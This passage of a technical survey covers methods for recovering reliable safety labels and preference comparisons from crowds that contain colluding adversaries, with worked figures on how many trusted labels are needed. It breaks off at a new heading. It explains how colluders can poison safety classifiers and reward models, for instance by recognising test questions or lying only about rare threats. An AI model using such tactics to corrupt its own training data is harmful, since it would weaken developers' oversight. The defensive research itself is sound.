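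The penalties also wouldn't identify the bloc of three in the first example. Its members agree with the majority on nearly every text, so under the soft version they would have the lowest penalties in the crowd.

### Looking for errors that coincide

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, look directly for mistakes that people make together. With reports coded as +1 and −1, the average product of two annotators' reports was earlier the product of their skills. If error rates can vary from text to text, it becomes

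average product = *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + 4 × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far *i* and *j* tend to err on the same texts. A one-coin annotator's error rate doesn't vary, so their covariance with anyone is zero, even with a colluder. Two members of the bloc each have a skill of 0.96. If they erred independently, their average product would be 0.92, but they always agree, so it is 1. The covariance term accounts for the missing 0.08.

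The operator doesn't know in advance whose covariances are zero. The method therefore works by trial:

1. Pick three annotators, assume that they follow the one-coin model, and calculate their skills from their pairwise agreements.
2. Use their agreements with everyone else to calculate all the other skills.
3. Calculate the covariance of every remaining pair.
4. Check whether more than half the crowd have positive skill and almost no covariance with anyone. If not, try another three.

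When nearly half the annotators are adversarial, about one in eight random trios is entirely honest, so drawing 35 trios gives a 99% chance of getting at least one that is all honest.

Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that the error estimates are consistent if at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* annotators follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time. The others may make any errors and collude perfectly, as long as their answers depend only on the text. The example just meets this condition, with eight honest annotators out of eleven. If only half the crowd is honest, the estimates can fail completely. They construct a case in which either half of the crowd could be the honest one, and the agreement rates would be the same.

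The analysis requires every pair of annotators to have many texts in common, so it suits a crowd in which each person labels everything or a large random share. The bound on the error shrinks only with the eighth root of the number of shared texts, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many. With 100 annotators and 1,000 texts shared by each pair, the bound is still too loose to be useful. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly outperformed existing ones on synthetic and real data when adversaries were present, so it may need much less data in practice.

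### Discarding extreme values

Most crowds have far less overlap. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) starts from a table with one row and one column per annotator, where each entry is the average product for a pair. For honest one-coin annotators, each entry is *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, so the table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other row. Pairs who share no texts leave gaps, and an attacker can corrupt their entire row and column.

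If annotator *j*'s skill were known, the entry for *i* and *j* divided by *s*ⱼ would give *s*ᵢ. The algorithm starts from guesses and repeats three steps for each annotator:

1. Collect one such estimate from everyone with whom the annotator shares texts.
2. Discard the *F* largest and the *F* smallest estimates, where *F* is the number of attackers the operator wants to withstand in any one person's set of neighbours.
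3. Average the rest.

Suppose an annotator gets estimates of 0.56, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 2.4, the last from an attacker. With *F* = 1, the algorithm drops 0.56 and 2.4 and averages the rest to get 0.61. An attacker's estimate can survive only if it lies among the honest ones, where it does little harm. The algorithm works with absolute values and determines afterwards which skills are negative.

Whether this succeeds depends on the graph of shared tasks, which links two annotators if the operator can compare them on common texts. No annotator can have more than *F* attackers among their neighbours, and the graph must be (2*F* + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group has a member with 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

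For example, suppose a crowd has an English-speaking team and a Spanish-speaking team. If each person shares texts with only a few members of the other team, the algorithm may discard all the evidence from that team as extreme. Each team could then settle on its own scale of skill, with no evidence to reconcile the two. An annotator with 2*F* + 1 neighbours on the other team always keeps at least one of their estimates after trimming. Ma and Olshevsky prove that, given exact entries for honest pairs, the algorithm recovers the honest annotators' skills if and only if the graph is (2*F* + 1)-robust. Real entries are estimated from a limited number of shared texts, so they contain random error.

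If the operator chooses at random which of *n* annotators to compare, each person needs slightly more than

log *n* + 2*F* log log *n*

neighbours, using natural logarithms. To withstand ten attackers among each person's neighbours in a crowd of 1,000, that is about 46 neighbours. The requirement is close to the best possible. Slightly below it, some placement of attackers almost always defeats every method in the class that Ma and Olshevsky consider, which contains methods whose estimates never drift further from the truth than their starting values.

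The tolerated share of attackers in a random assignment is

1 / ((2 + *e*) log log *n*),

where *e* is any small positive number. This is about a quarter of the crowd for 1,000 annotators, a fifth for a million and 16% for ten billion. The share falls towards zero as the crowd grows, but so slowly that it hardly matters. The formula is an approximation for large crowds. Under the exact condition, the share must stay below a quarter even if everyone shares texts with everyone else.

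Ma and Olshevsky compared the algorithm with twelve others. Their standard simulation has 80 workers and 1,600 tasks with two possible labels. Sixty workers are honest, with accuracies between 45% and 85%, and each labels about 4% of the tasks. The other 20 are adversaries who each label about 40% of the tasks, so they supply roughly three quarters of all labels. The adversaries work in five groups. Members of a group give identical answers, and 30% of those answers are right.

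In most variations of this simulation, the algorithm's error stayed below 20%, while the other methods' errors were above 60%. It was the only method that could handle as many as 28 adversaries out of 80. It also did best on 16 of 17 real datasets with added colluders. The exception was a set of 100 headlines labelled for surprise, where the original workers were wrong slightly more than half the time. Without added colluders, another method did better on some of the datasets.

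In the real-data tests, the colluders were wrong 90% of the time. This made their answers unusually useful to the algorithm, which reverses the answers of anyone with a negative skill. On the larger datasets, its error stayed near 10%, which is what an operator would get by reversing the colluders' labels. When Ma and Olshevsky varied the adversaries' accuracy in simulation, the error was highest, at about 35%, for adversaries who were right half the time.

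### Separating the honest group from the bloc

The two previous methods assume that honest annotators follow the one-coin model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows a full transition matrix for each honest annotator and uses only second moments, namely pairwise agreement rates.

With *K* labels, the honest annotators' agreement rates depend on at most *K*² numbers per person, or four when the labels are "safe" and "unsafe". If there are enough honest annotators, each one's row in the table of agreement rates is therefore a weighted combination of the others' rows. The attackers may coordinate after seeing all the texts. As long as they don't see the honest annotators' answers, their agreement rates with honest annotators fit the same pattern, but their agreement rates with one another may not fit it.

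The algorithm fills the gaps in the agreement table and removes isolated irregularities. It then writes each annotator's row as a combination of a few others and splits the annotators into two groups, based on whose rows are used to reconstruct whose. The operator has to say which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis choose either the larger group or the one containing a single trusted annotator. The second option could work even when attackers are the majority. The algorithm merges the other group's labels into one vote and counts it alongside the honest annotators' votes, as if it came from one extra person.

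In principle, the method works for a crowd of any size if more than *K*² annotators are honest, which means at least five for safety labels. Traganitis and Giannakis leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so there is no proof that the algorithm finds the right groups.

They tested it on a simulated crowd of 60 annotators who each labelled 20% of 5,000 items, and on six real datasets with added attackers. The attackers gave identical wrong answers on a chosen share of the items. On the rest, some attackers were always right and others made independent mistakes, as honest annotators do. The algorithm was more accurate than Ma and Olshevsky's in most of these tests, but when attackers who made independent mistakes targeted only a small share of the items, it put everyone in one group and detected no attackers.

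A safety operator should worry about colluding attackers who follow no error model. Suppose two colluders imitate honest annotators with 80% accuracy and lie together only about the 2% of texts they target. They would agree on 68.6% of texts, compared with 66.1% if their errors were independent. Even if the operator knew their accuracies, the two would need to share about 3,100 texts for this difference to reach three standard errors. Two annotators in the simulated crowd share about 200 texts. A larger bloc would be easier to find because it contains more such pairs.

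### From error rates to labels

An operator can find the right error rates or the right groups and still get the labels wrong. The next table covers the earlier crowd of eight honest annotators and three colluders, assuming the operator has estimated everyone's accuracy correctly and identified the bloc where necessary.

| How the operator combines the labels | Targeted texts called safe |
|---|---|
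| Majority vote | 20% |
| Log-odds weights for everyone, as Ma and Olshevsky use | 100% |
| Weights proportional to skill, one of Kleindessner and Awasthi's two rules | 50% |
| Bloc merged into one vote, as Traganitis and Giannakis do | 20% |
| Bloc excluded, Kleindessner and Awasthi's other rule | 3% |

Log-odds weights are the best choice when annotators' errors are independent, but when attackers collude, these weights can give three colluders who are each 98% accurate more combined influence than eight honest annotators who are each 80% accurate. An operator who suspects a targeted attack should therefore use the covariances between annotators to decide whose votes to count, even if this excludes people who are right about almost everything else.

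### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Who may deviate | What share | How dense the labelling must be | What the operator recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues, soft penalty | People who give every text the same label | Less than half, and fewer if honest annotators err | Random assignment, with labels per person growing like log *n* | Who is honest, except for inaccurate honest annotators |
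| Jagabathula and colleagues, hard penalty | Anyone, even after seeing the honest labels | No fixed limit, but damage grows with the number of attackers | Any pattern, which determines the possible damage | All but a limited number of labels, if most honest annotators never err |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Anyone whose answers depend only on the text | Just under half | Every pair shares many texts | Everyone's average error rate |
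| Ma and Olshevsky | Anyone | 1/((2 + *e*) log log *n*) under random assignment | About log *n* + 2*F* log log *n* neighbours per person | Honest annotators' skills |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | Anyone who can't see the honest labels | All but *K*² annotators in principle, or under half without a trusted annotator | No proven requirement | No proven guarantee |

Kleindessner and Awasthi's method tolerates about twice as many attackers as Ma and Olshevsky's, but it needs far more pairs of annotators to label the same items. With 1,000 annotators, it has to estimate almost 500,000 pairwise agreement rates, while Ma and Olshevsky's needs about 23,000 if each annotator shares items with 46 others.

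### What the operator gains by deciding who labels what

All four methods need several people to label the same texts, so none works when users label only their own messages. If the operator can assign texts, three simple measures make an attack harder.

The first defence is to limit how many texts each person labels. The five colluders who defeated 300 honest annotators succeeded only because they labelled everything. In Ma and Olshevsky's simulation, almost every method's error fell below 50% when adversaries labelled about as many tasks as honest workers. When the adversaries labelled 10% of the tasks, roughly twice as many as honest workers, they again dominated the results of the other methods.

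Random assignment also stops colluders from concentrating their labels on the texts they want to corrupt. Suppose each of the five colluders may label only ten of the 1,000 texts. If they can choose which ones, they can all pick the same ten and outvote the three honest annotators on those. When the operator assigns the texts at random instead, only about one text will have labels from two colluders.

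Finally, the operator can design the graph of shared tasks. Ma and Olshevsky suggest drawing a random graph first and then giving each text to two annotators it connects. On a site where users choose what to rate, the operator could suggest extra items to connect groups that have rated few of the same items. But the more partners an annotator has, the fewer texts they share with each one. An annotator who labels 1,000 texts, each with one of 46 partners, shares about 22 with each partner. The average product for a pair then has a standard error of about 0.2, which is large for skills between 0 and 1. This design isn't practical with ten labels per user.

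These measures limit what one account can do, but not how many accounts an attacker has. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that paid platforms make fake accounts harder to create because workers need credit cards or bank accounts. A public chatbot may have no such barrier. If five randomly chosen accounts label each text, a bloc with 5% of the accounts has a majority on about one text in 860, and a bloc with 20% has a majority on about one in 17.

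## How much trusted information is needed?

When most annotators are honest, some methods can identify whom to trust from the labels alone. When honest annotators are a minority, no amount of crowd data is enough. Suppose 30% of annotators are honest and 10% of texts are unsafe. Attackers who control another 30% of the accounts can shuffle the true labels among the texts, treat the shuffled labels as correct, and otherwise imitate honest annotators. The operator then sees two groups of equal size that disagree about which texts are unsafe, and cannot tell from the labels which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this argument to show that the operator must supply some ratings when fewer than half the raters are reliable.

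This is worse than the label-swap ambiguity. Both crowds call 10% of texts unsafe, so knowing that unsafe texts are rare doesn't help tell them apart. The content of the texts may not help either. If the attackers exchange the labels on whole kinds of text, for example by calling one kind of veiled threat harmless and one kind of joke abusive, a classifier can learn their labels as easily as the true ones.

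But each such crowd needs 30% of the accounts, so there can be at most three, and choosing among three answers takes little information. A random shuffle gives the wrong label to 18% of texts, so if each crowd's consensus is otherwise accurate, a false crowd would match 25 randomly chosen trusted labels less than 1% of the time. If the false crowd lies about only 2% of texts, ruling it out with the same confidence takes 228 randomly chosen labels. Fewer trusted labels are needed on texts where the crowds disagree, because a single label there rules out at least one crowd.

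### One rater who is better than chance

Under stronger assumptions, the operator doesn't need any trusted labels. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, studied how to find abusive posts from viewers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The site only has to know one person who is right more than half the time, and it doesn't need to know how much more. All raters follow the one-coin model. A rater's competence is the square of their skill, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is their accuracy, so it is the same for helpers and for equally consistent trolls. The algorithm has three steps:

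1. Code the votes as +1 and −1. For each pair of posts, multiply each rater's two votes and add up the products. The total tends to be positive if both posts are good or both are bad, even for trolls, who are usually wrong about both.
2. Compute the top eigenvector of this table. The signs of its entries split the posts into two groups.
3. Call one group good and the other bad, whichever way round agrees better with the known rater's votes.

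With *n* raters, *T* posts and average competence κ̄, the share of misjudged posts is, with probability 1 − η, at most

6 √[log *n* × log(4/η) / (*c* κ̄ *n*)] + 2/(κ̄ *T*),

where *c* is an unspecified constant. The theorem has three conditions. The raters' total competence must be at least log(4/η) × log *n* / *c*, *n*/log *n* must exceed 128/(*c* κ̄²), and *T* must exceed 2 log(4/η)/γ², where γ is the known rater's accuracy minus one half. At 95% confidence, the last condition means about 880 posts if the known rater is right 60% of the time, and 55 if they are right 90% of the time.

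This bound comes from a version of the paper that corrects an error in the published one. The bound's first term doesn't depend on the number of posts, so the bound approaches zero only if the number of raters also grows. The correction also seems to leave a gap in the proof. Step 3 is sure to pick the right side if the bound is below γ/2, but the stated conditions no longer guarantee that the bound is that small. If the known rater is barely better than chance, the method may therefore need more raters as well as more posts.

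In simulations, the method needed much less data than the theory suggests. With 1,000 raters who each voted on about 5% of 5,000 posts, the errors disappeared once average competence reached 0.3, which corresponds to every rater being right about 77% of the time.

One known rater is enough because the one-coin model leaves only two explanations of the votes. Colluders who label a shuffled collection don't follow that model. Ghosh and colleagues prove that *b* colluders add at most 6*b*/(κ̄ *n*) to the error, where κ̄ and *n* refer only to the other raters. If those raters are right 80% of the time, a group of colluders 1% as large can add 17 percentage points to the bound, and at 3% the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. The guarantee therefore holds even if most raters are trolls who lie independently, but it is useful against colluders only when they are a tiny minority.

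### Checking a few clusters by hand

Steinhardt and colleagues study a setting where most raters may collude but at least a fraction α are reliable. Each person rates randomly assigned items, and the project manager then rates a few items. The goal is to find the top fraction β of the items. An operator looking for abuse could rank texts by how unsafe they are and set β to 10%.

In a table with one row per person, each row marks the items that person would put in the top tenth. Reliable people make up a share α of the rows, and their rows are nearly the same, so they form a cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The manager can compare each cluster with a few of their own ratings and keep the one that matches best.

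Two people rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm has to fill in the table before it can find the clusters. It chooses the items in each row to fit that person's ratings, but limits the table's nuclear norm, which is easier to control than the rank. A low-rank table is built from a few basic patterns, so the algorithm can fill gaps in one person's ratings using those of people who rate similarly. It also limits each row to a share β of the items. Otherwise, a spammer who called half the texts unsafe would have more influence than an honest person who called a tenth of them unsafe.

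The algorithm then scores each completed row against the manager's ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction α of the rows, and converts the average into a list of items. The manager rates after everyone else, so the attackers can't adapt to those ratings.

With 99% probability, the listed items are on average at most ε worse than the true top items if

- each person rates at least a constant times 1/(β α³ ε⁴) items, and
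- the manager rates at least a constant times log(1/(αβε))/(β ε²) items.

If exactly 10% of texts are unsafe, ε = 0.1 means that at least 90% of the listed texts are unsafe. Neither requirement grows with the size of the project, as long as the numbers of people and items grow together. The next table omits the logarithm.

| Change | Ratings per person | Manager's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the honest share α | × 8 | unchanged |
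| Halve the tolerated error ε | × 16 | × 4 |
| Halve the share of items sought β | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ten times as many items for the same people | × 10 | unchanged |

When a smaller share of raters is honest, the crowd has to do far more work but the manager does almost no extra, because there are only a few more clusters to check. Both workloads can still be discouragingly large. If the constants were 1, an operator with 40% honest raters, β = 10% and ε = 0.1 would need about 1.6 million ratings from each person and 5,500 from the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of ratings per person could probably be reduced, but they show that the manager's number is close to the minimum. Reliable raters can make mistakes, but if they are right 60% of the time instead of always, the same guarantee takes 81 times as many ratings per person and 9 times as many from the manager.

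### Short lists and verified examples

Keeping several candidate answers and choosing among them later is an approach that applies to many learning problems. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defines two settings in which a share α of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. In the semi-verified setting, it returns a single answer but also receives a few examples known to be genuine. A short list is often possible because false data either resembles the genuine data and does little harm, or differs from it and forms a separate cluster.

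A solution in either setting can be converted into a solution in the other. Choosing among *m* candidates takes on the order of log *m* verified examples, so even a long list needs few of them. Conversely, an algorithm that needs *k* verified examples can produce a list of candidates by running on random sets of *k* untrusted examples. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, about (1/α)^*k* runs should include one on an entirely genuine set. With 20% genuine data and *k* = 3, that is 125 runs.

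Verified examples can't help if every answer on the list is poor. In Charikar and colleagues' method for estimating an average, the best answer's error is proportional to 1/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, and more untrusted data doesn't remove it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that for bell-shaped data, a longer list can reduce the error to any ε. The number of verified examples needed grows with log²(1/α)/ε⁴, regardless of how many dimensions the data has, but the length of the list grows exponentially with log²(1/α)/ε². For α = 25% and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the list would have about 10⁸³ entries.

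In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) found exactly how small the honest share of annotators can be when labels are yes-or-no. Each person labels *r* randomly chosen texts, and honest people err with probability *p*. If the honest share exceeds 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r* and there are enough people, a fixed number of trusted labels is enough to recover nearly all the true labels.

| Labels per person | Honest people never err | Honest people err 20% of the time |
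|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Suppose each person labels two texts and honest annotators make no mistakes. If more than 25% of annotators are honest, then more than 25% of the people who labelled the same two texts gave the correct pair of labels. There are only four possible pairs, so at least one has 25% support or less, and the operator can rule it out. Doing this for every two texts leaves only a few substantially different ways to label the whole collection, and the operator can use the trusted labels to identify the right one. If exactly 25% of annotators are honest, attackers can make all four pairs equally common, so the data contains no information about the correct labels.

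These thresholds aren't practical, because the number of people needed grows with the number of texts to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of labels each person gives. For 10,000 texts and two labels per person, that is roughly 100 million people.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) presents a method that needs much less data but more careful honest workers. Suppose 80% of the crowd is adversarial and the rest never err. If more than 80% of the crowd supports a label, at least one honest person does, so the label must be correct. When support is lower, the operator can get a trusted label for the text and remove everyone who got it wrong, so attackers must answer correctly or risk removal. The number of trusted labels doesn't grow with the size of the collection. But the proof requires honest workers' error rate on every text to be below α/16, where α is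 the honest share of the crowd. When 20% of the crowd is honest, the limit is 1.25%, which few people could meet on veiled threats.

### Weighting whole sources

An operator may also buy or collect labels from several sources, such as contractors or groups of users. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small trusted set. Their measure is the discrepancy, the largest difference that any classifier of the chosen type shows between its error rates on the source's labels and on the trusted labels. They then choose weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1 and minimise

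Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + λ √(Σ *w*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the discrepancy of source *i* and *m*ᵢ its number of examples. The first term favours sources that fit the trusted set. The second favours using many sources, and cross-validation on the trusted set determines λ.

The method worked well on image labels. The researchers divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500 and used one group as the trusted set. They tested 510 combinations of a labelling task and a type of corruption. With 50 of the other 59 groups corrupted, weighting clearly beat training on all the data in 468 cases and training on the trusted set alone in 442, and it was never clearly worse than either. The gain was smaller on reviews of 957 products, with 100 trusted reviews for each. The error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the data.

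Safety labels are harder because unsafe texts are rare. The next table gives the discrepancies that would result if 10% of texts were unsafe, the classifiers were flexible, and the data were unlimited.

| Source | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Flips every label | 1.00 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 |
| Honest, with 15% random mistakes | 0.15 |
| Marks everything safe | 0.10 |
| Lies about 2% of texts and is otherwise right | 0.02 |

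The source that flips every label gets the least weight, although its labels are perfectly informative once reversed. The source that marks everything safe looks better than an honest one, and the source that tells targeted lies looks best of all. If half the texts in the trusted set and in each source were unsafe, the discrepancy for marking everything safe would rise to 0.50. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open how large the trusted set has to be. In their tests it was as large as each source, so the results don't show that a few dozen trusted texts would be enough.

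### Testing people with hidden questions

Platforms more often use trusted labels to test individual annotators. They mix texts with known labels into the ordinary work and count each person's mistakes. The formula used earlier for miss rates gives these standard errors for a person's estimated error rate, in percentage points:

| True error rate | 25 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
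| 20% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Twenty-five test questions are easily enough to distinguish a helper who errs 5% of the time from a troll who errs 80% of the time. They are too few to estimate a person's transition matrix well, because its two columns, one for safe texts and one for unsafe texts, need separate estimates. Suppose someone misses 20% of unsafe texts. With 100 questions, of which 10% are unsafe texts, the estimate of that miss rate has a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. If half the questions are unsafe texts, the standard error falls to 5.7 points.

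Platforms often use fewer test questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes a default of at least four questions and 70% accuracy. With four questions, an annotator who guesses at random passes 31% of the time, while an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time fails 18% of the time. If 10% of the questions are unsafe texts, an annotator who marks everything safe passes 95% of the time. Using equal numbers of safe and unsafe questions would stop this annotator from passing.

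Test questions also use up labels that could have gone to new texts. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) calculates the best number of test questions for people who estimate numbers, such as prices. If the operator uses only test questions to work out how to correct each person's answers, that number is about the square root of the person's workload. For someone who gives 100 answers, it is nine, and the remaining uncertainty about the person does about as much harm as losing another nine answers. If the operator also uses agreement between people, far fewer test questions are needed, about one per person for a collection of 10,000 items. The formula doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, and agreement is misleading when people collude.

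With few test questions, the operator should also allow for workers scoring well or badly by luck. In a simulation with 31 workers and ten test questions, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) got better results by selecting fewer than ten workers than by using the whole budget. Its selection rule penalised workers whose reliability was uncertain.

### When trolls know the questions or lie selectively

Good test questions take a lot of work to write, so operators reuse them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice and flag questions from a small pool. Checco and colleagues show that workers who cooperate can recognise test questions even when the operator varies them automatically. Recognising the tests needn't lead to bad work, though. In an experiment with 244 workers, those who knew which questions were tests spent more time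 on them but didn't neglect the others.

A troll who can recognise test questions can hide by answering them correctly. If the troll flips 80% of labels otherwise but recognises half the test questions, the measured error rate is 40% instead of 80%. The operator then treats the troll's labels as weak evidence for the labels given, when they are evidence for the opposite labels. A troll who recognises every test question appears perfect and gets the largest weight.

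A troll who lies selectively can pass the test even if the questions stay secret. If the troll lies only about a kind of threat that makes up 2% of texts, 25 random test questions include no such threat 60% of the time, and 100 questions include none 13% of the time. Someone who answers all 100 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 3%, and all those errors could concern one topic. The operator can add questions on topics that attackers are likely to target, but has to guess the topics.

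Annotators can't recognize which texts will be checked if the operator chooses them after the labels arrive, as the manager does in Steinhardt and colleagues' method. This also works when users label their own texts, for which hidden questions aren't available. But an expert must then label different texts for each user, so checking 25 texts from each of 1,000 users would take 25,000 expert labels. Checking 100 texts from each of two suspected groups would take only 200 expert labels, and would estimate each group's overall error rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

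If the operator only wants to know what share of texts is unsafe, it may be cheapest to ignore the crowd and collect trusted labels on randomly chosen texts. In the earlier crowd of half helpers and half trolls, pooling 10,000 reports and correcting them together gave an estimate only about as precise as one from 150 such labels. Correcting each group's reports separately gave an estimate about as precise as one from 5,900.

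## Do the methods carry over to comparisons between responses?

The methods described so far start from labels on single texts, but developers of language models often show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, or which is less harmful. They then train a reward model to predict the answers by giving each response a score, and use the scores to train the language model. Most of the mathematics of annotator reliability carries over to comparisons, but nearly all the tests concern helpfulness or simulated robots.

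### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, an annotator prefers the first with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ)).

Two extensions allow for unreliable annotators. In the flip model, an annotator reports this preference with probability *q* and the opposite one otherwise, so the probability of choosing the first response is

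*q* σ(Δ) + (1 − *q*) σ(−Δ).

This is forward correction with a one-coin matrix. The other extension gives each annotator a signed trust coefficient α and replaces σ(Δ) with σ(αΔ). An annotator with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α < 0 tends to choose the worse response. The table shows how often each kind of annotator picks the better response.

| Annotator | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
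|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| Flip model, *q* = 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 79% |
| Signed trust, α = 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 88% |
| Flip model, *q* = 0.2 | 43% | 27% | 21% |
| Signed trust, α = −1 | 38% | 12% | 2% |

The flip model suits annotators who misclick or lie at a fixed rate, no matter how obvious the answer is. Signed trust suits annotators who make mistakes mainly when the choice is close, and trolls who lie most consistently when the answer is obvious.

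If the operator randomises the order of the responses, the first is better half the time. This makes both error rates equally easy to estimate, but the operator can no longer use the rarity of unsafe texts to reject a swapped solution.

Crowd-BT (2013) uses the flip model. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a signed trust coefficient for each annotator, which is negative for an adversary who ranks the items in reverse. Each coefficient can pass through zero during fitting, so the algorithm doesn't have to try different combinations of honest and dishonest annotators. The proof of convergence requires a starting point close to the true values.

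Crowd-BT needs trusted comparisons to set its starting values. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, avoid this with an EM algorithm for the signed model. With the scores held fixed, it estimates an annotator's trust as

Σ *d* / (2 Σ κ*d*²),

where *d* is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and κ is a positive weight. Someone who usually rejects the higher-scoring response gets a negative sum and so negative trust. Like other EM algorithms, it may settle on a solution that isn't the true one.

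### Learning whom to trust, ignore or invert

These methods score a fixed list of items, while a chatbot keeps producing new responses. TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) present in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, replaces the list with a neural network *R* that can score anything. It learns the network and every annotator's trust together by minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

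cross-entropy between σ(αₖΔ) and annotator *k*'s choice,

where Δ is now the difference between the network's two scores. Annotators don't have to judge the same pairs, so the method can run on feedback from chatbot users.

The slope of this loss shows why trust separates. For one comparison, the slope with respect to αₖ is

[σ(αₖΔ) − *y*] × Δ,

where *y* is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Training moves αₖ against the slope. Suppose Δ is 2 and αₖ is zero. Choosing the first response gives a slope of −1 and raises trust, while choosing the second gives +1 and lowers it. Annotators who keep contradicting the network therefore end up with negative trust, and their choices then train the network in reverse, which is the inversion of labels discussed earlier.

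If an annotator chooses at random, the slopes cancel on average when αₖ is zero. If αₖ is 0.5, the average slope is (0.73 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.46, which pushes trust back down. At −0.5, an equally strong push moves it back up. This analysis holds the network fixed, but the network also changes during training, so it doesn't prove that trust converges.

Hosseini and colleagues also rescale the trust values so that the largest has size 1, and reduce the influence of annotators whose trust is near zero.

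### What the comparisons can't determine

The predictions depend only on the product of trust and score difference. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, after rescaling, the comparisons determine the scores up to an additive constant and a global sign. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. The predictions also stay the same if the sign of every score and every trust value is flipped, which is the label-swap ambiguity again. A language model trained on the flipped scores would learn to give the responses that honest annotators like least.

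Hosseini and colleagues call the constant harmless, which is true for training a policy. But a safety classifier needs a threshold between safe and unsafe, and comparisons alone can't provide one because both responses in a pair may be unsafe. A few trusted labels on single responses could set the threshold and determine the sign.

The proof requires a chain of shared comparisons linking all the annotators with nonzero trust. Suppose one annotator compares only responses 1 and 2, and another compares only 2 and 3. Flipping the signs of both the second annotator's trust and the score difference between 2 and 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't determine the sign of one annotator's trust relative to the other's. Chatbot users rarely judge the same pair. Using one network to score all the responses still connects their data, because it must give similar responses similar scores,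 but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Why the method needs a reliable majority

TriTrust-PBRL settles the sign through its starting point. The network initially scores everything zero and all annotators have equal trust, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to everyone's choices. If reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, this update moves the scores in the right direction. Trust then rises for annotators who agree with the scores, which reinforces that direction. If adversarial annotators are the majority, the same process leaves the scores reversed.

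Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four annotators. The table shows how often training found the right orientation in 200 runs.

| Annotators | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial annotators. Starting from zero, the method found the right orientation in about 99% of runs in which reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when there were equal numbers of each. Random annotators hardly affected this threshold, so the reliable ones didn't have to be a majority of the whole crowd.

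Every annotator in these tests supplied the same number of comparisons. In a real crowd, a few trolls who each supplied many comparisons could presumably dominate the first update even if most annotators were honest.

The method inverts feedback only from annotators who lie consistently. In a group of four, trust in the adversary settled near zero when it lied at random half the time and became slightly positive when it lied a quarter of the time. As with the earlier methods, a troll who lies only about veiled threats would probably keep high trust. Inversion also assumes that annotators share one objective, so it could override people who sincerely disagree.

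### Tests on simulated robots

The policy experiments use simulated robot control, not safety text. Simulated annotators compare short recordings of movement, and the robot learns from a reward model trained on those comparisons. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, a robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL swept an object into a target about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method that TriTrust-PBRL builds on, gives every annotator equal weight, and its success rate stayed near zero. RIME, which filters suspicious comparisons one at a time, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. The gaps were smaller when a random annotator replaced the adversary.

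An adversary was often more useful than a random annotator. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average score was 263 with two reliable and three random annotators, and 533 when one of the random annotators was replaced by an adversary. Hosseini and colleagues ran each setting five times, and the same change helped in three of the four mixtures where they could make this comparison.

With the same reward network, the flip model learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, against 950 for signed trust. But the simulated annotators had signed coefficients of 1, 0 or −1, which favoured the signed model. The result might reverse with trolls who flip a fixed share of their answers.

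### Estimating reliability while training a language model

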